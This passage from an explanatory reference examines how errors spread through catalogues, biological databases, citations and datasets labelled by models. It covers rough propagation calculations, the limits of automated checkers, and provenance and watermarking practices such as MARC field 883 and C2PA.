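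iNaturalist has measured how many errors remain after users have checked its records. In early 2024 it asked experienced users to identify random samples of records and treated their answers as correct. It reports that in the second of these tests, 97 percent of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79 percent of those that still needed identification, and that in the third, with a sample of 10,000 records, 95 percent of Research Grade records were correct. In an independent check by 50 experts, 97 percent of plant records from Western Australia were also correct, Botany One reports.

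About 3 to 5 percent of Research Grade records therefore have a wrong name. Checking by other users probably accounts for only part of the difference between 79 and 97 percent, because users are less likely to agree on records that are hard to identify, such as a blurred photograph or an obscure beetle.

The tests don't show how many of the remaining errors began with the app's suggestions, because people also misidentify species without help. The app could still make some errors harder to catch. If one user accepts a wrong suggestion and a second user sees the same suggestion and agrees, both votes on the record come from that suggestion.

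Error rates can also be much higher for some groups of species. In *Log computer vision taxon guesses*, a thread on the iNaturalist forum, a user who works on fungi complains of vast numbers of imprecise or wrong Research Grade records. Many fungi can't be identified to species from a photograph, and some can't even be identified to genus. The user suggests measuring errors in the training data separately from the model's errors. This is one person's experience, but an average of 95 percent could hide systematic errors of this kind.

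iNaturalist's regular tests of its model can't separate the two either. They use Research Grade records, and a post in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* explains that the right answer is whatever the community chose, not an expert's opinion. As with the mislabelled tobacco documents, the test can therefore reward a model for repeating a common mistake.

By this measure, accuracy has stayed about the same while the model has grown, according to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*. That makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but the score could also stay level if the model and the community's names drifted in the same direction. The three expert tests in 2024 were too close together to show whether errors are growing, but repeating them every year would show this.

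### Why are complete traces so rare?

In all four cases, people had a chance to stop the error. Journal editors accepted the strange phrase, authors submitted references to papers they can't have read, and iNaturalist users agreed with wrong names. Small communities had fewer people to catch errors, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost none.

Finding an error in an archive is much easier than showing that a model learned it there. Many developers don't disclose their training data, and even a disclosed source such as Common Crawl is so large that few researchers outside big companies can search it. Katz and colleagues could count the machine-translated Yiddish pages because mC4 is public.

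Archives also seldom record which material a machine wrote. Wikipedia tags articles made with its own translation tool, but text pasted in from a chatbot wouldn't get that tag. The researchers who studied the Swahili edition had to identify bots by usernames ending in "bot". A reference list doesn't show which entries came from a chatbot, and many protein database entries don't name their source either.

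"Vegetative electron microscopy" was unusually easy to trace because almost nobody would write it by chance. A wrong date, or a beetle recorded under the name of a similar one, looks like any other entry, and many people could make the same mistake independently. The known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to which errors are most common.

Researchers could prove the link between an archive and a model by training the model twice, with and without the faulty records, and comparing the results. That requires access to the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. To trace the errors from the model into new records, they would also need those records to be labeled with the model that wrote them.

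## How far can one error be multiplied?

If librarians overlook an error as often as they overlook misspellings, the error probably ends up in about three or four catalogue records. The number could grow without limit if libraries copied each wrong record more than about one and a half times on average. The share of wrong annotations in an archive is even harder to predict. If software writes 80 percent of new annotations, that share could settle anywhere from under 1 percent to 14 percent, depending mainly on how many errors a check removes before the annotations are stored.

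These are this reference's own rough calculations, not published results. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the calculations are more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting the error rate of a particular archive.

### How many records carry one error?

Suppose that five libraries import the same wrong record and that each error has a 64.2 percent chance of remaining, as in Beall and Kafadar's study of misspellings. The expected number of wrong records, including the original, is:

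1 + 5 × 0.642 = 4.2

With a hundred libraries it would be about 65. The number rises in proportion to the libraries because they all copy the same shared record.

An error can spread further if other libraries copy the copies. Suppose that libraries copy each wrong record c times on average, and that 64.2 percent of these copies keep the error. One wrong record then leads to 0.642c new ones, each of those leads to another 0.642c, and so on. The expected total is:

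1 + 0.642c + (0.642c)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.642c)

The formula works only while 0.642c is below 1, so c must be below about 1.56. Above that, each wrong record leads to more than one new wrong record on average, and the total grows without limit.

The table also shows the results for 59 and 70 percent, roughly the range that Beall and Kafadar's sample allows.

| Copies of each wrong record (c) | 59% of errors remain | 64.2% remain | 70% remain |
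|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 8.7 | 27 | no limit |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The uncertainty hardly matters with one copy per record, but with 1.5 copies the total could be 9, 27 or unlimited, so predicting it would require very precise data.

Even when errors reach an average of 2.8 records, most may stay in one. If the number of copies varies at random around an average of one, about 53 percent of errors stay in the first record, while about 5 percent reach ten or more. Even if c were 2, about 59 percent of errors would stop spreading by chance, because nobody copied the first few wrong records or someone corrected the copies. Even with "no limit" on spread, a wrong record for a book can reach only as many catalogues as there are libraries with the book.

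The average c can also be misleading if some books are much more popular than others. Suppose half of all errors are in records with a c of 1.5, half are in records with a c of 0.5, and the copies are as popular as the originals. The average c is still 1, but the average total is about 14 instead of 2.8.

In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury apply the same kind of sum to citations. In their model, about a tenth of references go to papers from the previous year, and authors copy the rest from that year's reference lists. Each citation therefore leads, on average, to 0.9 new ones a year later and eventually to a total of 10, including itself. Popularity has a large effect here too. Totals much above 200 are very rare if all papers are equally likely to be cited, but if some papers are more attractive than others, the most attractive can reach about 300,000 before higher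 totals become similarly rare.

### How far have real errors spread?

The best comparison is with the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied in references to twelve physics papers. Each distinct misprint appeared 3.7 times on average, and the average for a single paper ranged from 1.7 to 8.2. These figures are close to the table's results for c between 1 and 1.25, but that could be a coincidence, because physicists' habits may not resemble librarians'.

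More recent errors seem to have spread less. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight computer-science conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 739 invalid references, which either had wrong details or cited papers that nobody could find. The most common one appeared in 16 papers, the next two in seven and five, and no other appeared more than three times. The average number of appearances per invalid reference must therefore be between about 1.1 and 2.1. This average would be higher with more conferences, since Google Scholar lists 220 citations of the most common invalid reference.

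That reference gave the wrong title for a paper about a method called AugMix. The likely source is the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to review papers, which returned the wrong title. If so, the 16 papers may all have copied from one place, like the five libraries, and not from each other. GhostCite also includes a survey of 94 researchers, in which 72.6 percent of those who answered said they mostly get references from Google Scholar's "cite" button, and 4.8 percent said they mostly copy them from other papers. Long chains of copies may therefore have become less common in computer science, but a mistake in a central source can still reach many papers. In the same survey, 41.5 percent said they paste references without checking them.

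One error can spread much further. Promponas and colleagues found the misspelling "Putaitve" in 99 protein entries. But researchers notice such errors because they have spread, so a famous example is a poor guide to how far the average error spreads.

Misspellings are probably also easier to catch than wrong subject headings or captions. If 90 percent of errors of meaning remained after each copy, one copy per record would lead to 10 wrong records instead of 2.8. At 1.11 copies per record, the number of wrong records would grow without limit.

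### What share of an archive ends up wrong?

A second calculation follows an archive in which people and software both label new items, and each new model learns from everything stored so far. It has four inputs:

- a is the share of new annotations that software writes.
- h is the error rate of the annotations that people write.
- d is the error that a model adds to what it learned, in percentage points.
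- v is the share of the model's errors that a check finds and corrects before storage.

If a share e of the archive is wrong, a model trained on it gets e + d of its new annotations wrong. After the check, (1 − v)(e + d) remain. The error rate among all new annotations is therefore:

(1 − a)h + a(1 − v)(e + d)

The archive stops getting better or worse when its new annotations are wrong exactly as often as its old ones. Setting this expression equal to e and solving for e gives the long-run error rate:

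e = [(1 − a)h + a(1 − v)d] / [1 − a(1 − v)]

Suppose that people get 2 percent of annotations wrong, each model adds 3 percentage points, software writes 80 percent of the new annotations and nobody checks them. The long-run error rate is then (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3)/0.2, or 14 percent. The table gives the rate for other values of a and v.

| Machine errors caught (v) | Software writes 50% | Software writes 80% | Software writes 95% |
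|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 14% | 59% |
| 35.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The 35.8 percent is the share of misspellings that the libraries in Beall and Kafadar's study corrected. It stands in for the share of machine errors a modest check would catch, since nobody has measured how often archives catch them before storage.

Even a modest check has a large effect because it is repeated in every round. Each time, it removes some of the model's new mistakes and some that the model learned from the archive, so the next model learns fewer.

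If checking removes 60 percent of machine errors, the share of machine labels doesn't affect the archive's accuracy. This break-even point is d/(h + d), here 3/5, where h is the human error rate and d is how much higher the machine error rate is before checking. Replacing people with software makes the archive worse below this point and better above it, where checked machine annotations are more accurate than unchecked human ones. Checking the human annotations as well would raise the break-even point.

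If nobody checks anything, v is zero and the formula becomes simpler. The archive's error rate is h + ad/(1 − a), and that of a model trained on it is:

h + d/(1 − a)

With 80 percent machine labels, the model's error rate is 2 + 5 × 3, or 17 percent. The factor of 5 is the same as in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, where (m + k)/m equals 1/(1 − a). Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much a bias can grow, whereas this calculation assumes that every model adds the full d.

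An archive can do without new human labels if the check is good enough. When a is 100 percent, the long-run rate is (1 − v)d/v, or 0.3 percent if the check catches 90 percent of errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a case close to this one, in which software analysed each mathematical proof several times, then checked whether the problems it had reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human labels, and quality checks found that they agreed well with experts' judgements. Two rounds are too few to show a long-run rate, and captions may be harder to check in this way.

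Published error rates for protein databases can't confirm the inputs, because very different inputs can produce the same error rate. Schnoes and colleagues found a 40 percent error rate among new entries in GenBank NR. If human errors are negligible and nobody checks, a long-run rate of 40 percent is consistent with 80 percent machine labels and a d of 10 points, or with 95 percent machine labels and a d of 2.1 points. The 49 percent that Jones and colleagues estimated for annotations copied from similar proteins is just as ambiguous. The percolation model of Gilks and colleagues is more realistic for proteins because it includes databases of different quality.

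### How quickly would the errors build up?

Old records slow the change. If an archive grows to G times its original size, the share of the distance to the long-run rate that remains is:

1/G^(1 − a(1 − v))

An archive that starts with 2 percent errors and gets 80 percent of its new annotations from software, without checking them, would have 6.4 percent errors after growing tenfold. After growing a hundredfold it would have 9.2 percent, still well below the 14 percent it would eventually approach. An archive with a large, accurate collection could therefore add machine labels for years before the damage became obvious.

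Taori and Hashimoto's theorem has a longer form that accounts for old records. For a dataset that grows tenfold with 80 percent machine labels, it limits the growth of a bias to about 2.5 times d instead of 5 times d. This may be one reason the bias in their first experiment grew by only 0.8 points.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's misprint model also approaches its limit slowly. If authors make a new misprint in 1 percent of references and 20 percent of authors consult the original, the model gives a long-run error rate of 4.8 percent. After 4,300 citations, the expected rate is still 4.0 percent. The actual rate for the 1973 paper with about that many citations was 4.6 percent.

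Errors would build up much faster if developers trained each model only on the newest annotations. With the same inputs, 12.7 percent of new annotations would be wrong after ten rounds.

### Do models learn every error and add the same number each time?

The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a model learns all the errors in its training data. In the audit of mislabelled tobacco documents, LayoutLMv3 repeated the old label on about 76 percent of the pages that had a new category. If models passed on 76 percent of the archive's errors, the long-run error rate without checking would be 7 percent instead of 14. If they passed on 57 percent, as the simpler word-based classifier in the same audit did, the rate would be 5 percent. Models may pass on an even smaller share of random errors but nearly all systematic ones.

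The human error rate of 2 percent is probably too optimistic. Audits found that 10 to 12 percent of the labels in that document collection and in ImageNet were wrong. If the human error rate is 10 percent and machines produce 80 percent of the labels, the long-run error rate is 22 percent without checking, 7.3 percent with the modest check and 2.4 percent with the strong one.

The error that a model adds, d, is its error rate minus the error rate of its training labels. A model with 17 percent errors has a d of only 3 points if 14 percent of its training labels were wrong. In Tencent's caption experiment, d was about 4 points for the model trained on the best captions but about −4 for the one trained on the worst. A d of 3 points is therefore plausible, but d may vary between archives, even in sign.

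Better models should lower d, but harder items should raise it. In Shin and colleagues' addition experiment, errors in the unfiltered labels grew as the sums became longer. An archive might have a similar problem if it captioned its clear photographs first and left the damaged ones for later.

Later models can also correct old labels, which the formula leaves out. *LoopTool* (2025) describes a system that trains models to use software tools. When the model's answer differs from the stored label, a second model judges which is wrong, and the system uses that judgment to clean its data. Suppose such a process repaired 20 percent of an archive's old errors each time the archive doubled in size, without creating new ones. With 80 percent machine labels and no other check, the long-run error rate would fall from 14 to 7 percent.

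### What if the check misses the same errors every time?

The formula treats v as constant, but a check may always catch some kinds of error and never catch others. Suppose each model adds 2 points of error that the check always catches and 1 point that it never catches, and that the check catches every human error the model repeats.

The first model has an error rate of 5 percent, with 2 points from human labels and 3 of its own. The check catches four fifths of these errors, so an archivist would measure v as 80 percent, and the formula would predict a long-run rate of 1.0 percent. But the errors the check never catches build up to 0.8 × 1/0.2, or 4 percent. Errors in the new human labels add another 0.4 points, for a total of 4.4 percent. By then the check catches only 32 percent of the model's errors, although the check hasn't changed.

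Evidence on how often models share their mistakes is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of grading software and found that both tended to be wrong on the same items. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped little when they checked other systems' work. The overlap averaged 16 percent for research tasks and 21 percent for programming. A second checker from another developer could therefore catch many errors that the first missed, at least on some tasks.

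A check can also become less effective as the model that writes the annotations improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had models of different sizes solve maths problems and used another model, GPT-4o mini, to check the solutions without seeing the right answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 12 percent of the smallest model's wrong answers, but 55 percent of the more convincing wrong answers from a much larger model. This means that v in the formula fell from 88 to 45 percent.

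A better model could therefore leave an archive with more errors. With 80 percent machine labels, a d of 3 points and a v of 88 percent give a long-run rate of 0.8 percent. If d falls to 1 point but v falls to 45 percent, the rate rises to 1.5 percent.

Stronger checkers accepted only 5 to 9 percent of wrong answers on a set of harder problems, but one of them rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong. GhostCite found a more extreme case when it tested whether 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 could identify invalid references. On average, they caught 46 percent of the invalid references but also rejected 70 percent of the valid ones. An archive that removed every reference they rejected would lose most of its correct references, and v doesn't include that loss.

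Hidden errors don't always build up as the example suggests. Rajput and colleagues also simulated a simple classifier with a checker that accepted every answer in one region of the data. In one version, accepted answers became training labels, as they would in an archive, while rejected ones got correct labels. The share of wrong answers that users received fell from 33 to 30 percent. Training on the corrected answers apparently also reduced the hidden errors, but a perfect checker would have left far fewer wrong answers.

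### Which inputs matter most?

The number of wrong records depends most on c, especially near the point where growth becomes unlimited, while the share of wrong annotations depends most on v. With 80 percent machine labels, raising v from 0 to 90 percent cuts the long-run error rate from 14 to 0.7 percent, a factor of 20. With the modest check, raising d from 1 to 6 points increases the rate from 1.9 to 7.2 percent, and raising h from 1 to 10 percent increases it from 3.6 to 7.3 percent. The share of machine labels matters a great deal if nobody checks them, but much less with even a modest check.

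| Input | Value used | Measurement that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that remain after copying | 64.2%, from misspellings | Follow wrong subject headings and captions through several catalogues |
| Copies of each wrong record (c) | 0.5 to 2 | Record where each library obtained its copy |
| Share of machine labels (a) | 50 to 95% | Count the new annotations that software wrote |
| Human error rate (h) | 2% | Have experts recheck a random sample of human annotations |
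| Error added by the model (d) | 3 points | Train a model on data with a known error rate and compare its error rate on new items |
| Machine errors caught (v) | 0 to 90% | Have experts examine a random sample of annotations before the check, then count how many of the errors it catches |

To measure v, an archive needs a source of right answers other than the checker. In another experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the checker's verdicts suggested that about 3 percent of the answers users received were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14 to 32 percent. The most useful test for an archive would show whether a checker is especially likely to accept its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) offers a design for this, comparing how often a model accepts its own wrong answers about medical images with how often it accepts those of other models. The comparison allows for the fact that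 some models accept almost any answer and some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

Experts make mistakes too, which can distort low error rates. Suppose that 3 percent of annotations are wrong, and that experts notice 90 percent of the wrong ones but also reject 2 percent of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of 0.9 × 3 + 0.02 × 97, or 4.6 percent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this, which in terms of errors is:

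true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (4.64 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 3 percent. Before using it, an archive must test its experts on items whose right answers are certain.

A quicker method estimates an archive's error rate from a model trained on its labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how each example affects the trained model and counts those that would fit better under another label. On a standard set of small pictures, its estimates were 54 to 96 percent of the true error rate, even though the model had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. An estimate of 5 percent would therefore mean a true rate of roughly 5 to 9 percent. Checking 5,000 pictures takes less than half a minute on one graphics processor. The method would probably miss the error in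 an archive that labelled every water tower "lighthouse", because it would have no correctly labelled towers for comparison.

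## Which records of origin limit the spread of errors?

The most useful record of origin shows which model wrote an annotation, what source the model used and whether a person has checked the result. It also stays with the annotation when someone copies it. Few library records do all of this yet, and there is little direct evidence that such records reduce errors. Translation models have learned better when their machine-written training text carried a tag, but no library or museum seems to have measured whether labels make its catalogue more accurate.

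### What should a record of origin contain?

A record of origin lets people and software treat some annotations differently from others. Suppose the Nebraska historical society had kept a full record with its "lighthouse" caption:

| Item | Entry for the caption | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Software run by the society | Filter out machine captions, or give them less weight in training |
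| Method | Captioned from the picture alone | Look for the mistakes typical of that method |
| Model version | Captioner 2.1 | Recall every caption by a version with a known fault |
| Date | 3 March 2025 | Redo the oldest captions first |
| Confidence | 0.62 | Check doubtful captions first, or give them less weight |
| Source record | None (new caption) | Trace a copied error to its source and pass on the correction |
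| Human review | None | Filter for checked captions, and measure how much reviewers miss |

Recording the model version helps most with systematic errors. If the society learns that version 2.1 captions white water towers as lighthouses, it can find that version's captions and redo them. If the label said only "AI-generated", the society would have to search the captions of every model it had used.

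Suppose an archive has 80,000 machine captions, 8 percent of them wrong, and 20,000 human captions, 2 percent of them wrong. Overall, 6.8 percent are wrong. A developer who drops the machine captions cuts the error rate to 2 percent but loses four fifths of the data. Giving each machine caption a quarter of the weight of a human one keeps all the pictures and gives a weighted error rate of 5 percent.

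Origin is only a rough guide to accuracy, though. Jones and colleagues found that protein annotations based on similarity were less reliable than others. But in Tencent's experiment, machine captions trained better models than alt-text from the web, so a filter that kept only the alt-text would have made the models worse.

### How does a library mark a machine-made subject heading?

MARC, the library record format, has had field 883 since 2012. The field links to another field in the same record and describes where that field's content came from. It resulted from *Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (2012), a proposal by the German National Library, the Library of Congress and OCLC.

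A guide from BVB, the Bavarian library network, includes a real example. In June 2021, software at the German National Library gave a publication the subject heading "Longitudinal method". In MARC, the entry for that heading has these parts:

| Part of field 883 | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First indicator | 0 | Fully machine-generated (1 means partly, 2 means not at all) |
| Subfield 8 | a link number | Connects the entry to the heading |
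| Subfield a, process | aeplcsh | Headings assigned by a program called the Averbis Extraction Platform |
| Subfield c, confidence | 0.00340 | On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
| Subfield d, date | 20210615 | 15 June 2021 |
| Subfield q, agency | DE-101 | German National Library |
| Subfield u, link | a web address | Leads to a description of the process |
| Subfield x, expiry | empty | Would give the date when the heading's validity is expected to end |

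The confidence value looks low, as does the 0.05483 for the heading "Avantgarde" in another BVB example. These values are probably the program's internal scores, not the chance that the heading is right. A library that imported only headings with a value above 0.5 would reject both without learning whether either was wrong. To use such scores, a library would first have to compare a sample of headings at each level of confidence with the books. Bryant and Dortmund's *Striking the right balance* (2025), a summary of discussions among library metadata managers, includes unreliable confidence scores among the recurring complaints.

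The expiry date is useful because software improves. In an example from the official definition, the Library of Congress' *883* (2020), a program called "deweyclassifierv0.1" assigned a Dewey number in January 2012 that was valid until the end of 2014. The version number is in the program's name because field 883 has no separate place for it.

The field has no subfield for human review either. "Partly machine-generated" could mean that a person checked the heading or that a person wrote half of it. Subfield w can hold the number of the record from which a library copied the data, which someone would need to trace an error, but it can't hold that record's version.

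### Who uses field 883?

The German National Library, the clearest case, added about a million online publications in 2020, far too many to catalogue by hand. Mödden (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and bibliographic control*, explains that the library stores the date, the software configuration and the confidence value with each machine-made subject annotation. It also passes standardised information on the annotations' origin to other libraries in MARC.

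The library uses this information in its public catalogue, which gives priority to the human-assigned subjects when a publication has both human and machine ones. Staff also use it to compare the two. Over five years they reviewed about 18 percent of the automatically classified online publications in one series, and the machine's broad subject category matched the human one in 76 percent of cases. Agreement reached 92 percent in law, but the software did poorly on subjects with few training examples, such as South American history.

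The library trains its software on publications that people have classified. This should keep the software's own mistakes out of its training data and so prevent a feedback loop. Mödden doesn't compare this with training on machine-made categories, so a fall in error is plausible but hasn't been measured.

The 883 field seems less important elsewhere. In WorldCat, every part of it is optional and it isn't indexed, according to OCLC's *883 Metadata Provenance*, so cataloguers can't use it to search for machine-made headings. There seems to be no published count of records that contain it. OCLC's newer instructions for AI-generated metadata use a different field.

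### What are the newer rules for AI-generated records?

Libraries have two main alternatives to field 883. Field 588 holds a note in ordinary words, usually about the record as a whole. Libraries can also add subfield 7 ($7) to a single field to show where its content came from.

If AI wrote a WorldCat record and no cataloguer has compared it with the book, OCLC recommends that the library add a note in field 588, such as "Record generated by AI on May 21, 2024". If a cataloguer has made the comparison, the library leaves out the note. A cataloguer who reviews the record later may delete the note.

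OCLC's note therefore marks records that nobody has checked. It is less useful for tracing errors later, because a record without a note could come from a person, from a model whose work someone reviewed, or from a library that ignored the rule. If a model turns out to have a systematic fault, nobody can find the reviewed records it produced. Some of those records will still contain the fault, because reviewers miss errors, as the libraries in Beall and Kafadar's study did.

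Bryant and Dortmund report that librarians are unsure when AI-generated content becomes simply "cataloger-reviewed content", as an imported record does after it is checked. A permanent warning could mislead readers about a record that an expert has thoroughly corrected. A library could avoid both problems by keeping the model's name and adding the date of the review. Harvard's draft guide, *Alma AI metadata assistant*, partly follows this approach. It tells cataloguers to verify every AI-made element and remove the note in field 588 before sharing a record with WorldCat, but lets them keep subfield 7 on the summary.

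Subfield 7 has another advantage for training data. A Library of Congress standards paper points out that people may build a dataset from single fields instead of whole records. A developer who extracts only the summaries from a million records leaves behind every note in field 588. A label in subfield 7 of the summary field is more likely to survive, provided the developer's software keeps that subfield.

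Organisations write subfield 7 in different ways. An example in OCLC's *2025 AskQC office hour member Q&A* uses codes for the kind of information, the part of the field it describes and the source. Ex Libris, which makes the library system Alma, writes "Generated by AI". Software that looks for only one form will miss the other.

Ex Libris has used AI since February 2024 to add languages, summaries and subjects to records that its customers share. By June 2025 it had enriched about 245,000 of them, according to *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025). In *AI Bibliographic Records Enrichment*, Ex Libris says it marks these records in field 588 and subfield 7. The marks don't identify which model produced the data, because Ex Libris uses several, and it doesn't plan to show whether a person reviewed the records. Libraries can therefore filter out all the AI data, but not just the output of one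 faulty model.

The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), whose member libraries contribute records under shared standards, has tried to produce common guidance. In September 2024 it set up a task group, which considered both field 588 and subfield 7. The group submitted its final report to PCC's policy committee on 16 October 2025, according to PCC's page for the group. Its work ended on 11 December, according to *Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols, 2026). In May 2026, PCC updated its advice on cataloguing AI-generated works, which is a separate question because a person can write the record for an AI-written book.

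Slides from the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI, 2025) list provenance for unreviewed AI output, and updating it as needed, as parts of best practice. Like OCLC's rule, they emphasize unreviewed material.

Transcriptions have even fewer shared rules. When Mia Ridge asked other specialists in November 2025 how they recorded the use of transcription software, the one respondent she quotes knew of no established standard. Ridge (2026) argues in *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?* for naming the tool and its version so that libraries can see where a newer tool would make a big difference. She describes an unusually detailed label from the software company Axiell. When its AI extracts a keyword from a description, the label gives the exact characters used, a confidence score and the time, so someone who doubts the keyword can check it against the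 source text.

### How do scientific databases record their evidence?

Biologists have been recording the origins of annotations for longer. Every Gene Ontology (GO) annotation needs an evidence code, such as ISS for similarity to another sequence. The code IEA marks electronic annotations that no curator has reviewed individually. When curators base an annotation on similarity, they also name the similar protein.

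GO's guidelines tell curators to copy annotations by similarity only from proteins with experimental evidence, which limits each chain of copying to one step. Curators need GO's evidence codes to follow this rule, because the codes show which annotations come from experiments and which were inferred.

An evidence code describes the kind of evidence behind an annotation, not its quality. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) checked older electronic annotations (coded IEA) against later experiments and found them about as reliable as those that curators had inferred without experiments. A user who discarded everything marked IEA and kept everything a curator had approved would therefore have lost a lot of data for little gain in accuracy.

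GenBank has an "inference" qualifier for similar information. A typical entry, "similar to DNA sequence:INSD:AY411252.1", gives the type of evidence, the database, the number of the source record and, after the dot, its version. If that record later moves to version 2, software can find the annotations that still rely on version 1. Structured sources of this kind let Goudey and colleagues find annotations whose source had disappeared. This is good evidence that provenance helps people find suspect records, but it doesn't show that anyone then corrected them.

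### What happens to the record when a file is copied?

A picture often loses its record of origin when it leaves an archive. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a group led by the Library of Congress, describe how websites and social media frequently strip or change a file's metadata. The archive's own record remains accurate, but people who see the copy can't see that record.

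One way to record a file's origin is to attach a signed statement to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such statements, called Content Credentials. Software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and lists what happened to the file, for instance that a camera took the picture or an AI tool edited it. It then signs the hash and the list with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Google's Pixel 10 phones, some Sony cameras and some Adobe programs support the standard.

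A caption can have a valid signature and still be false. If the historical society signed its photograph and caption, the credential would prove that the society had published the word "lighthouse", but not that the picture shows a lighthouse. Murray and Sternfeld also distinguish authenticity from accuracy, and warn that users may mistake a technical signal for an endorsement.

Credentials can disappear too. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's credential, and a dataset builder who resizes millions of pictures may also remove theirs. Many annotations are stored outside the image file, such as alt-text in a web page's code and subject headings in a catalogue. C2PA is therefore better suited to recording how AI changed a picture than to tracking errors in its description.

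Murray and Sternfeld neither recommend nor reject AI, and they call for more research and cooperation instead of a single technical solution. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists several basic questions the working group still has to answer, including how to link a derivative file to its original and how to certify that a copy is accurate and complete. The group is now preparing tiered recommendations, according to New Zealand's National Digital Forum (NDF).

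Archives can also keep proof of a record's authenticity outside the file. ARCHANGEL, a British project that ran from 2017 to 2019, stored digital fingerprints of records in a ledger shared by several institutions. It also developed fingerprints for video that still matched after someone saved it in another format. But the trial was small, and each institution needed staff and equipment to maintain the system.

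An AI system can also look up the original record instead of relying on a copy. Developers have used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data, to let chatbots search the Rijksmuseum's collection. Murray and Sternfeld note that the chatbot gets any change to a record immediately, without retraining. A corrected caption would then replace the wrong one in the next answer, although the model might still have learned the old caption during training.

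### Can watermarks identify machine-written captions?

A watermark puts a signal of machine origin in the words themselves, so the signal remains when someone copies the text without its metadata. Google researchers developed an early version to recognise Google's own machine translations on the web and avoid training on them.

Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*. A translation program usually has several good candidates for each sentence. A secret rule turns each candidate into a series of ones and zeros, and ordinary text gives about equal numbers of each. The program picks a good candidate with more ones than usual. Anyone who knows the rule can test a collection of text for too many ones. The method identified most of the watermarked translations with little loss of quality. The study did not test whether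 later translation models made fewer mistakes.

Short captions are hard to identify this way. Suppose that watermarked text averages 60 percent ones. A watermarked caption with ten digits would have about six ones, but 38 percent of ordinary ten-digit captions would have at least six. With 1,000 digits, ordinary text would reach 60 percent less than once in a billion times. A watermark could therefore show that one model wrote most of a collection's captions, but not which captions it wrote.

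Newer watermarks work on a similar principle. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's SynthID on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no drop in users' quality ratings. Thoroughly rewriting or translating the text weakens the watermark.

Watermarked text can leave traces in a model trained on it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected such training when as little as 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. This could help prove that a model was trained on a particular archive, a link that researchers could only infer for "vegetative electron microscopy". But someone would have to watermark the archive's machine-generated text beforehand.

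### How do model builders use these signals?

When transcripts carry no record of whether a person or a program produced them, developers have to guess. OpenAI trained its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, some of which came from older speech-recognition programs. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team tried to filter these out. Older programs often left out commas or wrote everything in capitals, which people rarely do. The filter missed some machine transcripts, which the team found only by inspecting sources on which an early model made many errors. The paper doesn't report how Whisper would have performed without the filter. The same clues would be much less useful now, because newer programs punctuate properly.

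The best experimental evidence for labels of origin comes from machine translation. Developers often take human-written text in the target language and have a machine translate it back into the source language, which gives them extra sentence pairs for training. In *Tagged Back-Translation* (2019), Caswell, Chelba and Grangier added a tag to each machine-written source sentence. This worked better than the leading alternative, slightly scrambling the machine text, for English to Romanian, and equally well for English to German. They concluded that scrambling had helped mainly by showing the model which sentences were synthetic.

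In this case, a simple label of origin produced a measured improvement. But the machine text was only the input, and the model learned to produce the human text in each pair. With machine-generated captions, the model learns to write the machine text itself.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) address errors more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, using one random string to mark statements that agreed with the rest of the data and another to mark statements that didn't. The models later made more use of new statements marked with the first string than of those marked with the second. Models can thus learn which labels indicate reliable statements, at least in a small artificial test. Nobody seems to have tried this with machine captions from a real archive.

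Recent documentation of training data covers machine-written material more openly, but often only in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the public summaries that developers of general-purpose models must provide. Developers use it to report whether they used synthetic data and which models generated the data. Such a summary can show that a developer trained on another model's output, but readers can't use it to find an individual caption.

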